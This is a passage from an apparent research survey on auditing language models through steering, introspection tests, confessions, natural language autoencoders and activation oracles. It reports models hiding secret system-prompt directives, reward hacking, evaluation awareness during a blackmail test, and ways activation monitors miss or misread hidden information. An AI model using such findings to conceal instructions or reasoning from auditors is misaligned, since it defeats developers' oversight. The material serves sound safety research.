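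It is also unclear what these vectors represent. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) reused 16 prompt pairs written by Hua and colleagues in 2025, which begin "You are talking to a real user" or "You are talking to an AI evaluator". In six open-weight models, the resulting direction separated test prompts from ordinary ones fairly well at the best layer. But it hardly predicted which prompts would lead a model to say it was in a test, and for most of the models a random direction did just as well. Steering four of the models towards the evaluator side still made three of them say more often that they were in a test. A researcher who saw only the steered responses might conclude that steering had revealed a suspicion the model already had on those prompts, but the unsteered data give little support for that.

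*Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) reports that steering GPT-OSS-20B with sycophancy features raised evaluation awareness about as much as steering it with scheming features. So a model that mentions tests more often under steering may just be producing more of what researchers seem to expect.

### Hidden instructions

An experimenter who gives a model a secret instruction can check what the model says about it. Shi, Tifft and Xing (2026), in *Selective Disclosure of Hidden Directives in Reasoning Models*, put such an instruction in the system prompt, along with a ban on phrases like "based on my instructions". Some instructions were harmless, such as recommending index funds, and others were harmful, such as steering clients away from diversified investments. Qwen3-14B referred to its instructions or to the ban in 43.4% of its chains of thought when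 the instruction was harmful and in 29.5% when it was harmless. The difference seems to come more from the conflict between the instruction and the expert role the model had to play than from the harm itself.

Shi and colleagues computed a direction for hiding by taking activations under prompts with concealment instructions and subtracting activations under prompts without them. Without steering, MiniMax-M2.5 wrote that its system prompt told it to recommend an invented cryptocurrency. Steered towards hiding, it wrote that as a financial adviser it should recommend the coin. Across 480 responses, moving from negative steering (away from hiding) to positive steering (towards it) cut explicit references to the system prompt from 43.8% to 21.9%.

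A second model that read only the chain of thought flagged a hidden instruction in 92–94% of cases at every steering strength. It also flagged 42.5% of MiniMax's chains when there was no hidden instruction, but the result was the same in Qwen3-14B, where the false-alarm rate was only 5%. The vector therefore changed how the model talked about the instruction but did not remove the signs of following it, such as treating one product as the winner before weighing the others.

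Steering a model against hiding tests whether it can be made to disclose what it withholds. In Qwen3-14B, strong steering of this kind raised explicit references from 10.8% to 18.8%. A random vector of the same size raised them to 17.5%, which was not significantly different. Without this control, the steering direction would have appeared to promote disclosure.

### Directions for acquired behaviour

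Fine-tuning can give a model a habit that appears only under rare conditions, such as answering in French whenever the prompt contains a certain code word. Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026), in *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, used activations to make such a model describe its habit. They ran the model on its own fine-tuning prompts and on ordinary ones, and took the difference between the average activations as the direction for the habit. They then trained a small add-on that keeps the model's activations close to this direction while it answers general questions such as "Is there anything unusual about how you respond?" A second direction keeps the description in English, because otherwise the model tends to perform the habit and reply in French.

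This method uses a steering direction as part of the training target, so it isn't steering in the usual sense. When Kutsyk and Zieliński applied the same directions while the model ran, without training, they didn't get the effect on the one dataset they tried. Replacing the real direction with a random one produced no correct reports.

They tested eight versions of Qwen3-14B, seven with a hidden habit and one without. They asked each version 100 questions, five times each, and counted a question as a hit if at least one of the five answers described the right behaviour. The average hit rate was 66%, compared with 39% for an earlier method that trains one add-on for use on many models. The reports also seem to depend on what the model has learned, not only on the data. In five snapshots from the French model's training, the hit rate was at most 8% while the habit was weak or absent, and above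 50% once the model had mostly acquired it.

However, 29% of all answers confidently described a habit the model didn't have, compared with 59% for the earlier method. The answers in the training examples open with words like "Yes. One thing a user might find unusual is", which presuppose there is something to report. Kutsyk and Zieliński could sort the right answers from the wrong ones because they knew what the models had learned. An auditor who didn't know this couldn't work out how many of the answers were right.

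### Telling an honest answer from an induced one

In *Steering Might Stop Working Soon*, a vector made small Gemma models call a falcon an owl. That vector came from the same kind of subtraction as the facts vector. The procedure doesn't guarantee that the answer it brings out is true, or that the model's other activations support it.

The honesty vector from the study of censored models shows how this could go wrong. Its honest reply begins with "Yes" and admits to a bad purpose, while its dishonest reply begins with "No" and denies one. The vector may therefore push a model towards admitting things, much as Guan's vector for consciousness turned out mostly to push towards saying yes. This does little harm when the question is why the police detained Liu Xiaobo. But if an auditor adds the vector and asks a model whether it has a secret goal, the model might say yes even if it has none.

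How much an admission is worth depends on how often each kind of model makes it. Let p be the auditor's initial probability that the model has a secret goal, a the chance that a steered model with such a goal admits it, and b the chance that a steered model without one "admits" it anyway. Then

$$P(\text{goal} \mid \text{admission}) = \frac{p\,a}{p\,a + (1-p)\,b}$$

Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden goal, and that a model with one admits it 80% of the time when steered. If steered models without a hidden goal falsely admit to one 60% of the time, an admission raises the probability of a hidden goal only to about 13%. If they do so 2% of the time, it raises the probability to about 82%. The steered model's answer looks the same in both cases. Estimating the rates of true and false admissions requires steering models whose goals are already known, including some with nothing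 to hide.

Even then, the estimates may not apply to the model under audit. Steering worked much better on one Qwen3 model than on another, and a goal that emerged in training might be represented quite differently from one that researchers implanted. The known answers also have to be right. In the censorship study, another language model supplied them, so that model's own score of 97.8% is partly circular.

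Another option is to ask the model to check its own answers. When Casademunt and colleagues showed the censored models their answers as if another model had written them, the models classified them as truthful or untruthful with 86% and 83% accuracy, averaged over truthful and untruthful answers. Asking directly whether the last answer contained anything false worked less well. Qwen3-VL-8B answered yes for 52% of its truthful answers but only 21% of its untruthful ones. An auditor without the list of facts could easily have trusted those admissions.

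When the correct answer isn't known, a steered statement is best treated as a lead, and its value depends on whether it contains something an auditor can check. If the statement is that the model switches to French after a code word, the auditor can try the code word. If it includes a file name or a date, she can look it up, but a bare "yes, I was hiding something" gives her nothing specific to check. A specific detail that turns out to be correct is strong evidence, because the steering vector is unlikely to have supplied it.

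The results of steering against evaluation awareness are also hard to check, because the right answer is what the model would do in real use. For common behaviours, such as how often the model refuses requests, a developer can compare steered tests with real use. For the rare and serious acts that honeypots test for, there may be no real cases to compare with. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5, from June 2026, mentions tests significantly more often than earlier models, but that this has had only modest effects on its behaviour so far.

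## Self-reports about internal processing

In their 2025 tracing study, Lindsey and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 through two parallel routes. One estimates the approximate sum, and the other uses only the last digits, 6 and 9, to determine that the sum ends in 5. Together they produce 95. When the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, it described the standard school method of adding 6 and 9 to get 15, carrying the 1, and then adding the tens.

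That account is false, but not necessarily a lie. The model learned to add by predicting the answers to sums, and learned to explain addition from text written by people, who do carry the 1. Training a model to predict text doesn't ensure that its explanation matches its method. A model could give an equally fluent and unfounded answer when a user asks why it recommended a drug or whether it is hiding something.

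### Three conditions for introspection

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Jack Lindsey (2025) counts a self-report as introspection if it is accurate, if the state it describes caused it, and if nobody could have inferred it from what the model had already written. Each condition excludes reports that would meet the other two.

- Suppose an experimenter steers a model towards bread and it reports a thought about apples. The steering caused the report and no earlier text gave it away, but the report is wrong.
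- A model that calls itself a transformer-based language model is right. It learned to say so in training, though, and would say the same if engineers had secretly given it some other design. The fact it describes plays no part in producing the report.
- A steered model might ramble about bread for three sentences and then remark that it seems fixated on bread. This is accurate, and the steering did cause it, but only by way of the text. Any reader could have made the same remark.

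Lindsey adds a stricter condition, that the model must register *that* it has a thought before reporting it. If someone steers a model towards the word "love" and asks what it is thinking about, it may begin "I am thinking about" and then say "love" only because the steering made that word more likely. He doesn't claim to have shown directly that any model meets this condition. His main experiment tests it indirectly by asking whether the model notices anything unexpected, because making the word "love" more likely doesn't by itself produce an answer to a yes-or-no question.

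### Concept injection

Lindsey tested self-reports by creating the state himself, using a steering vector:

1. Ask the model to "Tell me about bread", record the activation just before it replies, and subtract the average activation for other words.
2. In a new conversation, explain that researchers can inject "thoughts" into the model's activations, and that they do this on some trials but not on others.
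3. Ask whether the model detects an injected thought and, if so, what it is about. Add the bread vector from just before this question until the end of the reply.
4. Count a success only if the model reports the thought before it has mentioned bread, and then names the right concept.

The order in the last step matters because a model that had already written "bread" could be reading its own output. Claude Opus 4.1, one of the two best models, succeeded in about 20% of trials at the best injection strength and layer, which was about two thirds of the way up. In 100 trials without an injection, it never claimed to detect one. That result is consistent with an underlying false-alarm rate of up to about 3%, but not with a rate near 20%.

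Lindsey tested whether the vectors had made the model more agreeable by injecting them while asking unrelated questions whose answer is no. The model didn't say yes more often. He also tested whether it claimed detections only to be able to talk about an injected concept such as bread. When he told it that it could discuss any concept it liked if it detected nothing, it still reported an injection in 18% of 50 trials. Random vectors had to be much longer to have any effect, and even then worked in only 9 of 100 trials.

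In another experiment, Lindsey put an out-of-place word such as "bread" into the model's reply and then asked whether it had meant to say that. Normally the model called it an accident. If he injected the bread vector into the activations before the word, the model more often accepted the word as its own, and sometimes made up a reason for having thought of it. Injecting the vector after the word didn't have a similar effect. So the model seems to use a trace of what it was about to say, which is a more natural use of internal information than answering questions about planted thoughts. But the made-up reasons show that a report can be partly introspective and partly invented. For example, when Opus 4.1 described an injected thought as "overly intense", the experiment supported only the detection and the topic.

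### What the models detect

Others have since repeated the experiment on models that anyone can download. Lederman and Mahowald used 821 concepts on two of the largest (*Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, 2026), and Macar, Yang and colleagues studied the smaller Gemma 3 in more depth (*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, 2026).

| Model | Detects an injection | Detects it and names the concept | False alarms |
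|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | – | about 20% | 0 of 100 |
| Qwen3-235B, best layers | 53.9% | 13.9% | 0 of 30 |
| Llama 3.1 405B, best layer | 31.7% | 12.9% | 0 of 50 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 10.8% | 4.6% | 0% |
| Gemma 3 27B without its refusal direction | 63.8% | 24.1% | 7.3% |

The rates aren't strictly comparable, partly because Lederman and Mahowald left out incoherent replies, but the basic effect clearly isn't peculiar to Claude.

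Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect that something is odd and then guess what it was, with the steering itself nudging some of the guesses towards the right word. When Qwen named a specific wrong concept, it said "apple" 74.8% of the time, whatever the vector stood for. Apple was also Llama's most common wrong answer. Having the model say the injected word in place of "Ok" before the question helped it name the concept much more than it helped it detect the injection.

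Some of the detections are doubtful too. At one setting where detection worked well, the steered Qwen model also said 29% of the time that it felt as though it had hands, and it said yes in 16.3% of coherent replies to an absurd question about Donald Trump injecting thoughts into a cow. It reported injected thoughts more often than it gave either of these answers, so a bias towards yes doesn't fully explain its detections. *Detecting the Disturbance* (Hahami, Sinha and colleagues, 2025) attributes a smaller Llama model's success on the yes-or-no question entirely to a general shift towards yes. But the same model could also identify which of ten sentences had received an injection, with up to 88% accuracy compared with 10% by chance, and a bias towards yes can't help with that task.

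Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, object that even a correct report of an injected thought may have little to do with monitoring activations. In the original design, "someone altered my activations" and "something here is unusual" are true on the same trials. The researchers added trials with no injection in which the prompt told the model that it was obsessed with some concept. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-32B often reported these as injected thoughts. When asked to choose among three answers (no intervention, a manipulated prompt, or altered activations), neither model could reliably tell the two kinds of interference apart.

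This fits the apples rather well. Singh and colleagues' result weakens any claim that the models recognise tampering as such, but it doesn't show that the models lack access to their internal states. A person can notice feeling strange without knowing whether the cause is a drug or bad news, and Singh and colleagues accept that detecting a state and knowing its source are different abilities. They also point out that a simple detector that triggered whenever an activation vector was unusually long could pass the original test without representing anything about the model's thoughts.

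Macar and colleagues found that Gemma 3 detects injections through interacting features rather than a single direction that means yes. Features in the layers just after the injection respond to many kinds of disturbance and suppress later features that otherwise produce the answer "No". The default "No" comes from training after pretraining. The pretrained model reported an injection about 40% of the time whether or not there had been one. In a family of models with published training stages, the ability to tell whether there had been an injection appeared only when developers trained on pairs of better and worse responses.

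Chat models often learn to deny having thoughts, and this habit also seems to hide some successful detections. Gemma detected far more injections after researchers removed its refusal direction. Adding one trained vector raised its detection rate on new concepts by 75 percentage points, with no extra false alarms.

### Signals that don't reach the answer

Smaller models mostly fail to detect changes to their own activations. In *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, Ferrara (2026) altered the activations of eight models with 0.5 to 15 billion parameters and asked them whether anything had changed. He measured how often a model gave a higher detection score to an altered run than to an untouched one. The models scored 0.5007, almost exactly the 0.5 expected from guessing.

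Probes could still detect the alterations in the two models Ferrara tested this way. At the altered layer, they told altered runs from unaltered ones with 95.8% and 75.0% accuracy, and at the last layer before the answer they made no errors. After fine-tuning on the task, a model correctly classified all 100 runs altered with directions it hadn't seen in training, as well as all 100 unaltered runs. One ordinary model always gave the same yes-or-no answer, but it stated lower confidence after an alteration. Ferrara attributes the failure to the step between the model's internal state and its verbal report.

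*All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026) reports that an injected "pain" state changed a model's behaviour and that probes could still detect it where the answer formed. A model could be trained to name the state without error, but without that training, no way of asking about it produced more reports than in matched controls, apart from one excess of 2.2 percentage points.

Success on a self-report test can also mean less than it appears to. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) asked the 32-billion-parameter OLMo 3 which of nine sentences they had altered with an injection. Early in pretraining, a probe could find the sentence 98.3% of the time, while the model guessed at chance. By the end of pretraining, the model was right 89.6% of the time. But even in a network with random weights, a probe found the sentence 37.2% of the time, against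 11.1% by chance. A large injection evidently has detectable effects throughout any transformer, trained or not. Reporting those effects is much easier than reporting how the model added 36 and 59, and Rubin and colleagues warn against treating success at the first as evidence of the second.

### The J-lens

A model's reports may include only some of its internal information. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, July 2026) introduced the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, to help determine which information can reach those reports. The method identifies what a model is poised to put into words, even if it never does.

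A Jacobian is a table of slopes. Each entry tells how much one output number changes when one input number changes slightly. Here the inputs are the numbers in an activation at some middle layer, and the outputs are the numbers in the activations at the top of the stack, for the same token and all later ones. The slopes depend on the prompt, so Gurnee and colleagues average them over 1,000 prompts:

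$$J_\ell = \text{mean}\left(\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},\,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,\,t}}\right), \qquad t' \geq t$$

where h with the subscript ℓ, t is the activation at layer ℓ for token t. Multiplying an activation by this table estimates what it would usually contribute at the top of the stack. The model's own final matrix then turns that into token scores. The averaging removes whatever the activation happens to do in one particular context, and leaves the words it would tend to produce if an occasion arose.

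In effect, each word has its own direction at each layer, and its score is the dot product of that direction with the activation, apart from some rescaling. Suppose an activation is (2, 1), and the directions are (3, 0) for "spider", (1, 1) for "web" and (0, 2) for "ant". The scores are 6, 3 and 2, so a researcher would read "spider, web, ant".

Given the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", Claude Sonnet 4.5 answers 8, and the lens shows "spider" in the middle layers although the word is not in the prompt. When the team replaced the spider direction with the ant direction, the model answered 6. On 50 questions of this kind, a swap changed Sonnet's answer as intended 70% of the time.

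Only about 25 of these directions are strongly active at any moment. Gurnee and colleagues use the term "J-space" for the set of activations that such small combinations can form. The J-space accounts for less than a tenth of the variation in the model's activations.

### What a model can put into words

The lens picks out directions by their effect on words, so we would expect them to have some connection to reports. To test whether reports depend on these directions specifically, Gurnee and colleagues took the model's full vector for a concept, such as a sport, and split it into the part inside the J-space, which made up only 6–7% of the vector, and the remainder. They then asked the model to think of a sport and name it, and replaced one of the two parts with the corresponding part of a different sport's vector. They did the same for other categories. Swapping the J-space part brought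 the new item into the model's five most likely answers 59% of the time, compared with 5% for swapping the remainder. The remainder's effect disappeared when they also stopped it from feeding back into the J-space.

The model has some control over these contents. When told to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying a sentence about a painting, it copied the sentence, and the lens showed "orange". When told to ignore a subject, it represented the subject less, but still more than if nobody had mentioned it.

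Much of the model's other processing doesn't use the J-space. Researchers gave the model a passage in Spanish and swapped the direction for "Spanish" with the one for "French". The model then said the passage was in French, and when asked for a famous author in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish when asked to, and noticed when a French sentence had been inserted, so some part of the model was tracking the language correctly even though its report was wrong.

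In another test, the model had to continue a text with lines of even length, which requires tracking how long each line is. It broke the lines in about the right place, but no numbers appeared in the J-space. When the team asked how long a line was, numbers did appear, and the model could answer. A question can therefore bring new information into the J-space, so a correct answer about a quantity doesn't show that the model was handling it in a reportable form before the question.

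The addition example probably falls on this boundary. When Claude Opus 4.5 calculated (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the lens showed 21, then 42, then 49 in successively later layers, so a model might well be able to report its intermediate totals. But if the process of getting from 4 and 17 to 21 is as automatic as keeping a passage in Spanish, even a sincere model couldn't describe it, and would answer a question about it from what it has read about arithmetic.

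Removing Sonnet 4.5's most active J-space directions made its writing about its stream of consciousness flatter and more mechanical, though still coherent. It had the same effect on the model's description of a person opening a letter from a long-lost friend. The J-space therefore seems to support vivid writing about anyone's experience, so its effect on the model's accounts of itself isn't good evidence that those accounts are true.

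The lens finds only concepts with a single-token name, so "prompt injection" shows up as two separate words. It lists concepts without showing how they relate, and at some positions the list makes no sense. In a test of whether one swap works across many kinds of question, only 76 of 192 swaps produced the expected answer. Readouts from roughly the first third of the layers are mostly noise, either because those layers hold nothing the model could say or because the method can't read them. Gurnee and colleagues don't think the lens is enough to catch dangerous plans, because misbehaviour that training reinforced often enough might become automatic and bypass the J-space.

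### Ratings from 0 to 9

Some researchers and developers ask models to rate their own states numerically, including in welfare assessments. Martorell and Bianchi (2026), in *Don't Ask*, tested such ratings on eight models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. They trained probes for four states (wellbeing, interest, focus and impulsivity) and recorded 100 ten-turn conversations with each model. At every turn, they asked the model to rate its state from 0 to 9, for example how happy it was. They kept these questions out of the later conversation so that one rating couldn't affect the next.

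The self-ratings were a poor measure of internal state before the rating question. Over a conversation, ratings of wellbeing, interest and focus rose while probe readings for the same states fell. Even where a rating and its probe were clearly correlated, the probe's reading before the question explained only 2.0% of the variation in ratings, compared with 13.6% for its reading just after. Asking for a rating shifted the probe's reading by about three standard deviations, and so did asking how long the last reply had been.

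Steering along a probe's direction changed the ratings by 0.9 to 2.1 points on average, so they aren't arbitrary and at least partly meet the condition about cause. But asking the question disturbs the state before the model rates it, and the ratings often describe the wrong state. A rating matched its own probe better than the other three probes in only 9 of 32 cases. Larger models did no better on either problem.

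Martorell and Bianchi acknowledge that the probes may be measuring the mood of the text more than any state of the model. The later probe reading also comes from the same activations that produce the rating, which could inflate the match between them. Neither point makes the ratings more credible, because a rating that doesn't track even the mood of the model's last reply is a poor measure of its internal state.

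### Training for candour

A developer can also train a model to admit misbehavior. In December 2025 OpenAI described a method it calls confessions. After GPT-5 Thinking answers, it is asked for a separate report listing the instructions it was supposed to follow, how far it complied with each, and where it was unsure or took shortcuts. A grader rewards the confession only for honesty, and the result doesn't affect the reward for the answer, so a model that cheated on a coding test keeps any reward it got by cheating and receives more for admitting it.

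OpenAI tested the method on tasks that tend to elicit invented facts, broken instructions, reward hacking and scheming. The model often confessed to faults that its answer had concealed, and training modestly improved its honesty. On average, it broke its instructions and then failed to confess in 4.4% of cases. That figure depends on how often the model misbehaves as well as how often it confesses. The result would be the same if it broke its instructions in 44% of cases and confessed to nine tenths of them, or broke them in 8.8% and confessed to half.

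Confessions mostly describe what a model did. A model can learn that it hard-coded five answers by rereading its own program, and another model with the same transcript could report that too. Such a confession doesn't meet the condition that a report not be inferred from the model's own text, but it is just as useful to an overseer. A confession is introspection only where it covers something the transcript doesn't contain, such as a motive, and the grader has much less evidence for checking that part.

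### Unable or unwilling

A false self-report can arise in two ways. The model may have no access to the process it describes, as is probably the case with addition. Or it may be able to report the information but say something else, as the censored Qwen models sometimes did about the Tiananmen protests.

A probe can't distinguish a model that conceals information from one that can't report it. Ferrara's probes could read the alteration perfectly just before the answer, but that doesn't show the models were concealing it. They had no evident reason to, and a model needed training before it could report the alteration at all. Better evidence of misreporting would be a model that uses information freely in other tasks, such as reasoning from it or answering indirect questions about it, and denies it only when asked directly. The J-lens could help, since the model could probably have named a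 concept that is active in the J-space.

Gemma's default "No" doesn't fit neatly under either heading. The model has a signal it could report, but training has taught it an answer that overrides the signal. Nothing in the experiments suggests an aim to deceive, although someone who relies on the answer is still misled.

Rewarding honesty can help with a model that withholds what it could report, but it may do harm with a model that can't see its own processing. If the grader doesn't know how the model added 36 and 59 either, it will give the best marks to the most convincing account. The model will then get better at explaining that it carried the 1, whether or not it used that method.

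## Translating activations into words

A developer who suspects that a chain of thought leaves something out can ask the model about it, but the model's answer may leave out the same thing. Activations are a more independent source, because the model computes with them and doesn't write them for a reader. If a description of the activations mentions a grader and the chain of thought doesn't, the developer has something to investigate. This check is becoming more necessary as models do more of their reasoning without writing it down.

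A probe can check for one property that the developer chose beforehand, but at the start of an audit she often doesn't know what to look for. Researchers have therefore trained verbalizers, language models that describe another model's activations in words.

### Natural language autoencoders

An autoencoder is a network that compresses its input into a code and then rebuilds the input from the code. In May 2026, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic introduced a version whose code is a few short paragraphs of English, in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) works like this:

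1. The researcher takes an activation h from the model she is studying, at one token and one layer, usually about two thirds of the way up.
2. A copy of the model, the verbalizer, receives a prompt that asks it to explain a vector. At one position in the prompt, h takes the place of a word's vector. The verbalizer then writes its explanation.
3. Another copy, the reconstructor, reads only this explanation and produces a guess ĥ at the original activation. It has only the layers up to the one that h came from, plus a final matrix.
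4. Training adjusts both copies to bring ĥ closer to h. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression, and the verbalizer by reinforcement learning, with a higher reward for explanations that lead to a smaller error.

The usual score is the fraction of variance explained:

$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\text{mean}\,\lVert h - \hat{h}\rVert^2}{\text{mean}\,\lVert h - \bar{h}\rVert^2}$$

where h̄ is the average activation and the double bars stand for the length of a vector. If guessing the average every time gives a mean squared error of 1 and the reconstructor gets it down to 0.3, the FVE is 0.7. The NLAs for three Claude models reached 0.6 to 0.8.

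Plain copies of the model write nonsense at first because they have never seen an activation in place of a word. The team therefore had Claude Opus 4.5 read snippets of text and guess what a model would be thinking about at the end of each. They trained the verbalizer to write these guesses and the reconstructor to rebuild activations from them, which gave an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4 before reinforcement learning. During reinforcement learning, a penalty kept the verbalizer's writing close to this style. Without these measures, nothing would keep the explanations readable, since the reconstruction error doesn't depend on whether a person can understand them.

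### How much the explanations get right

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used five tests where they could expect an activation to contain particular information, such as a user's occupation. Scores rose over training for all three models, though sometimes only slightly (from 83% to 86% on a classification test for Claude Opus 4.6). A model that read the original text would probably do well on all five tests, so they show that an NLA improves with training but don't show that it provides information beyond what is in the text.

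There is some evidence that a model's activations hold conclusions it can't or won't state when asked, and that natural language autoencoders (NLAs) can reveal them. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) asked Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, to infer things like the period of a book or the native language of an essay's author. Under almost every wording of the question, the model was more accurate when it read NLA explanations of its own activations than when it read the text. Claude Opus 4.8 did much better than Qwen3-8B from the text alone, which leaves less for an NLA to add.

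Individual statements in the explanations are often false. On a prompt for a couplet about a carrot, one explanation quoted the line "Wearing my white jacket", which was not in the prompt. The forum post *How robust are natural language autoencoders* quotes a finding that 64% of the Opus 4.6 NLA's claims about a text's theme were plausible, compared with 28% of claims about a named person or thing and 24% of claims about a detail. The false claims are usually related to the text's subject. For a passage on Korean historical records, for example, the NLA named a chronicle that the passage doesn't mention.

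Claims that recur at several neighbouring tokens are more likely to be true, so Anthropic's auditors look for repeated themes and give little weight to single statements. But each activation takes about 500 tokens to explain, so it is impractical to explain every token of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens.

### The audit of Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic used NLAs to examine Opus 4.6 before its release. An early version sometimes answered English messages in Russian. The NLA explanations kept referring to a Russian speaker long before the answer began, and before the prompt contained any plausible clue. The auditors suspected that some training examples paired a prompt translated into English with an untranslated response, and they later found such examples. This is very strong confirmation because the faulty data exist whether or not the NLA is accurate.

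The best-known finding is about evaluation awareness. In one safety test, the model learns that an engineer plans to shut it down and is having an affair, which gives it a chance to blackmail him. In one run, Opus 4.6 declined to blackmail him and wrote nothing about a test, but an NLA explanation included the words "This feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

To measure this more widely, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had a grading model read the NLA explanations for 50 random tokens from each response. A response counted as aware if at least one explanation referred to a test. More than 5% of responses counted as aware on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those ten the model never wrote that it was in a test. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) gives rates of 16% on a test of destructive actions in coding and 26% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of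 programming problems.

Nobody can observe what the model believed, so the team changed things that should affect such a belief and checked whether the measure followed:

- **Real use instead of tests.** The rate was under 1% on ordinary conversations from claude.ai. It was 2 in 50 on internal coding sessions, and both of those were about designing evaluations.
- **Steering.** Adding a vector for evaluation awareness raised the measure on all six evaluations they tried, and subtracting it lowered the measure, even on exams where the model wrote nothing about being tested.
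- **More realistic prompts.** After Claude rewrote the prompts to resemble real requests, the measure was equal or lower on all 11 evaluations, though several of the differences were small enough to be chance.

These checks make it likely that the NLA detects something real about the difference between tests and ordinary use, but they don't establish that it detects a belief. Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that a state that represented artificial prompts or a benchmark's format would respond to the same changes in the same way.

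The percentages are also hard to interpret. With 50 explanations per response, a small error rate adds up. If the grader or the NLA wrongly produced a reference to testing in 0.35% of explanations, and these errors were independent, 16% of responses would count as aware. The low rate on real conversations rules out such frequent errors in general, but errors could still be more common on text that looks like an exam. In the blackmail test, the measure was instead too low. It was below the rate at which the model openly wrote that it was in a test, partly because 50 tokens are a small sample of a long response. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend using the measure only to compare evaluations or conditions.

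### Useful to the reconstructor and false

Suppose a verbalizer wrote "dog" whenever an activation was about cats and "cat" whenever it was about dogs, and the reconstructor had learned to swap them back. The reconstructions would be as good as before, but every explanation that mentioned either animal would be wrong. Denamganaï (2026) proves in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* that if the verbalizer relabels its words consistently and the reconstructor undoes the change, every reconstruction score stays the same. Even a perfect score therefore doesn't guarantee that the explanations are true when read in their ordinary sense.

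*How robust are natural language autoencoders* compares two NLAs trained on Qwen2.5-7B, one in the usual way and one started on deliberately false guesses. After reinforcement learning, the two had almost the same fraction of variance explained (FVE).

| Starting guesses | FVE | Plausible claims |
|---|---|---|
| Claude's best guesses | 0.70 | 7.6% |
| Deliberately false | 0.68 | 0.7% |

Even the false guesses usually quoted the last word of the text correctly, which may partly explain the result because that word strongly affects the reconstruction. Reinforcement learning also made the ordinary NLA less accurate, since 21% of its claims had been plausible before it. Both NLAs were much less accurate than the one for Opus 4.6, so the exact percentages may not apply to large models. But the Opus NLA had a lower FVE (0.61) than either of them, which also suggests that FVE is a poor guide to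 whether an NLA's claims are true.

In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) tested individual claims in a released NLA's explanations by replacing each with a false alternative and measuring whether the reconstruction got worse. The reconstruction got noticeably worse for only about 2% of specific claims. That figure is a lower bound, because the test often misses information that the activation contains. In a toy setting where Dingeto knew every fact, the verbalizer and reconstructor developed private codes in all five standard training runs, with the reconstructor relying on false wording. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found little sign of such codes in the Claude NLAs, whose reconstructions got only slightly worse when the team paraphrased the explanations or translated them into French.

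To be useful for oversight, an explanation must help a reader tell a true account from a false one. Denamganaï tested this by asking a language model judge to pick the true account of a conversation from several. The false accounts had a detail or two changed. Scores run from 0% for chance to 100% for perfect accuracy, so if chance were 50%, a score of 12% would mean being right 56% of the time. With NLA explanations as evidence, the judge scored 12% on one model and about 25% on another. With the transcript, it scored 92% to 100%. The explanations were much better for working out which conversation an activation came from, which is closer to what training rewards.

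Researchers disagree about whether more training increases the number of invented details. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly constant, while Chen (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, found that unsupported details increased as the explanations became more useful. Chen's alternative, Flow-NLA, trains on the whole range of activations that would fit an explanation and curbs this increase. Bazzani and Mossing added a short final training stage in which a judge rewarded true claims and penalised false ones. This made the explanations considerably more accurate, but applying it throughout training made them vague. The judge can also check only claims about the text, not the claims about the model's reasoning that mostly interest an auditor.

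### Activation oracles and their blind spots

An NLA's verbalizer writes about an activation without being given a question, while an activation oracle, the subject of *Activation Oracles* (2025), answers a researcher's question about one. The oracle is usually a lightly fine-tuned copy of the model under study. It is trained on questions with known answers, such as questions about a system prompt withheld from the oracle or about the words just before the activation.

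*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) shows how researchers use an oracle. They give the oracle an activation and ask whether the model believes it is in evaluation or in deployment. They then repeat the question with the options reversed, because an oracle may be biased toward the option listed last.

Direct questions are convenient, but the oracle may guess the answer from the question itself. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that rewording a question could shift their oracles' scores by 10 points. Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) report in *Building Better Activation Oracles* that current oracles are often vague or wrong, and that a good score can mislead because the oracle may recover the original text from the activations and answer from that. The answers also come with no indication of confidence. In *Confidence and Calibration of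 Activation Oracles*, Torrielli and Schneider-Kamp (2026) got the most accurate answers and the most useful confidence scores by having the oracle score each possible answer. An auditor can do this only if she can list the possible answers beforehand.

In July 2026, Bersia and Gaintseva (2026) reported a more surprising failure in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*. They fine-tuned copies of Qwen3-8B to give clues about a secret word, such as "leaf" or "moon", without ever saying it. They then trained oracles on the activations of these copies and of the original model. The oracle trained on the "leaf" copy was the worst at reading that copy.

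| Oracle's training activations | Names the secret word | Names it or something close |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 94% | 99% |
| Model with a different secret word | 71% | 86% |
| Model with the same secret word | 35% | 51% |

The information still reached the oracle, since a probe could detect the secret word in the oracle's own activations. Removing the oracle's fine-tuning from layers 18 to 23 also made the word more likely to appear in its answers. When a model had two secrets, "leaf" and "moon", the leaf oracle tended to miss "leaf" but not "moon", and the moon oracle did the reverse. The oracle probably learned to ignore the secret because it was present throughout training but was never the answer to a question.

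The table covers the models that gave clues most freely. Every oracle did worse on models that refused to discuss their word, and the gaps were smaller. The study used only one base model and five words. Even so, adapting a reader to the model under audit is an obvious step, and in this study it hid what an auditor would want to find.

### Reward-hacking probes and VERITAS

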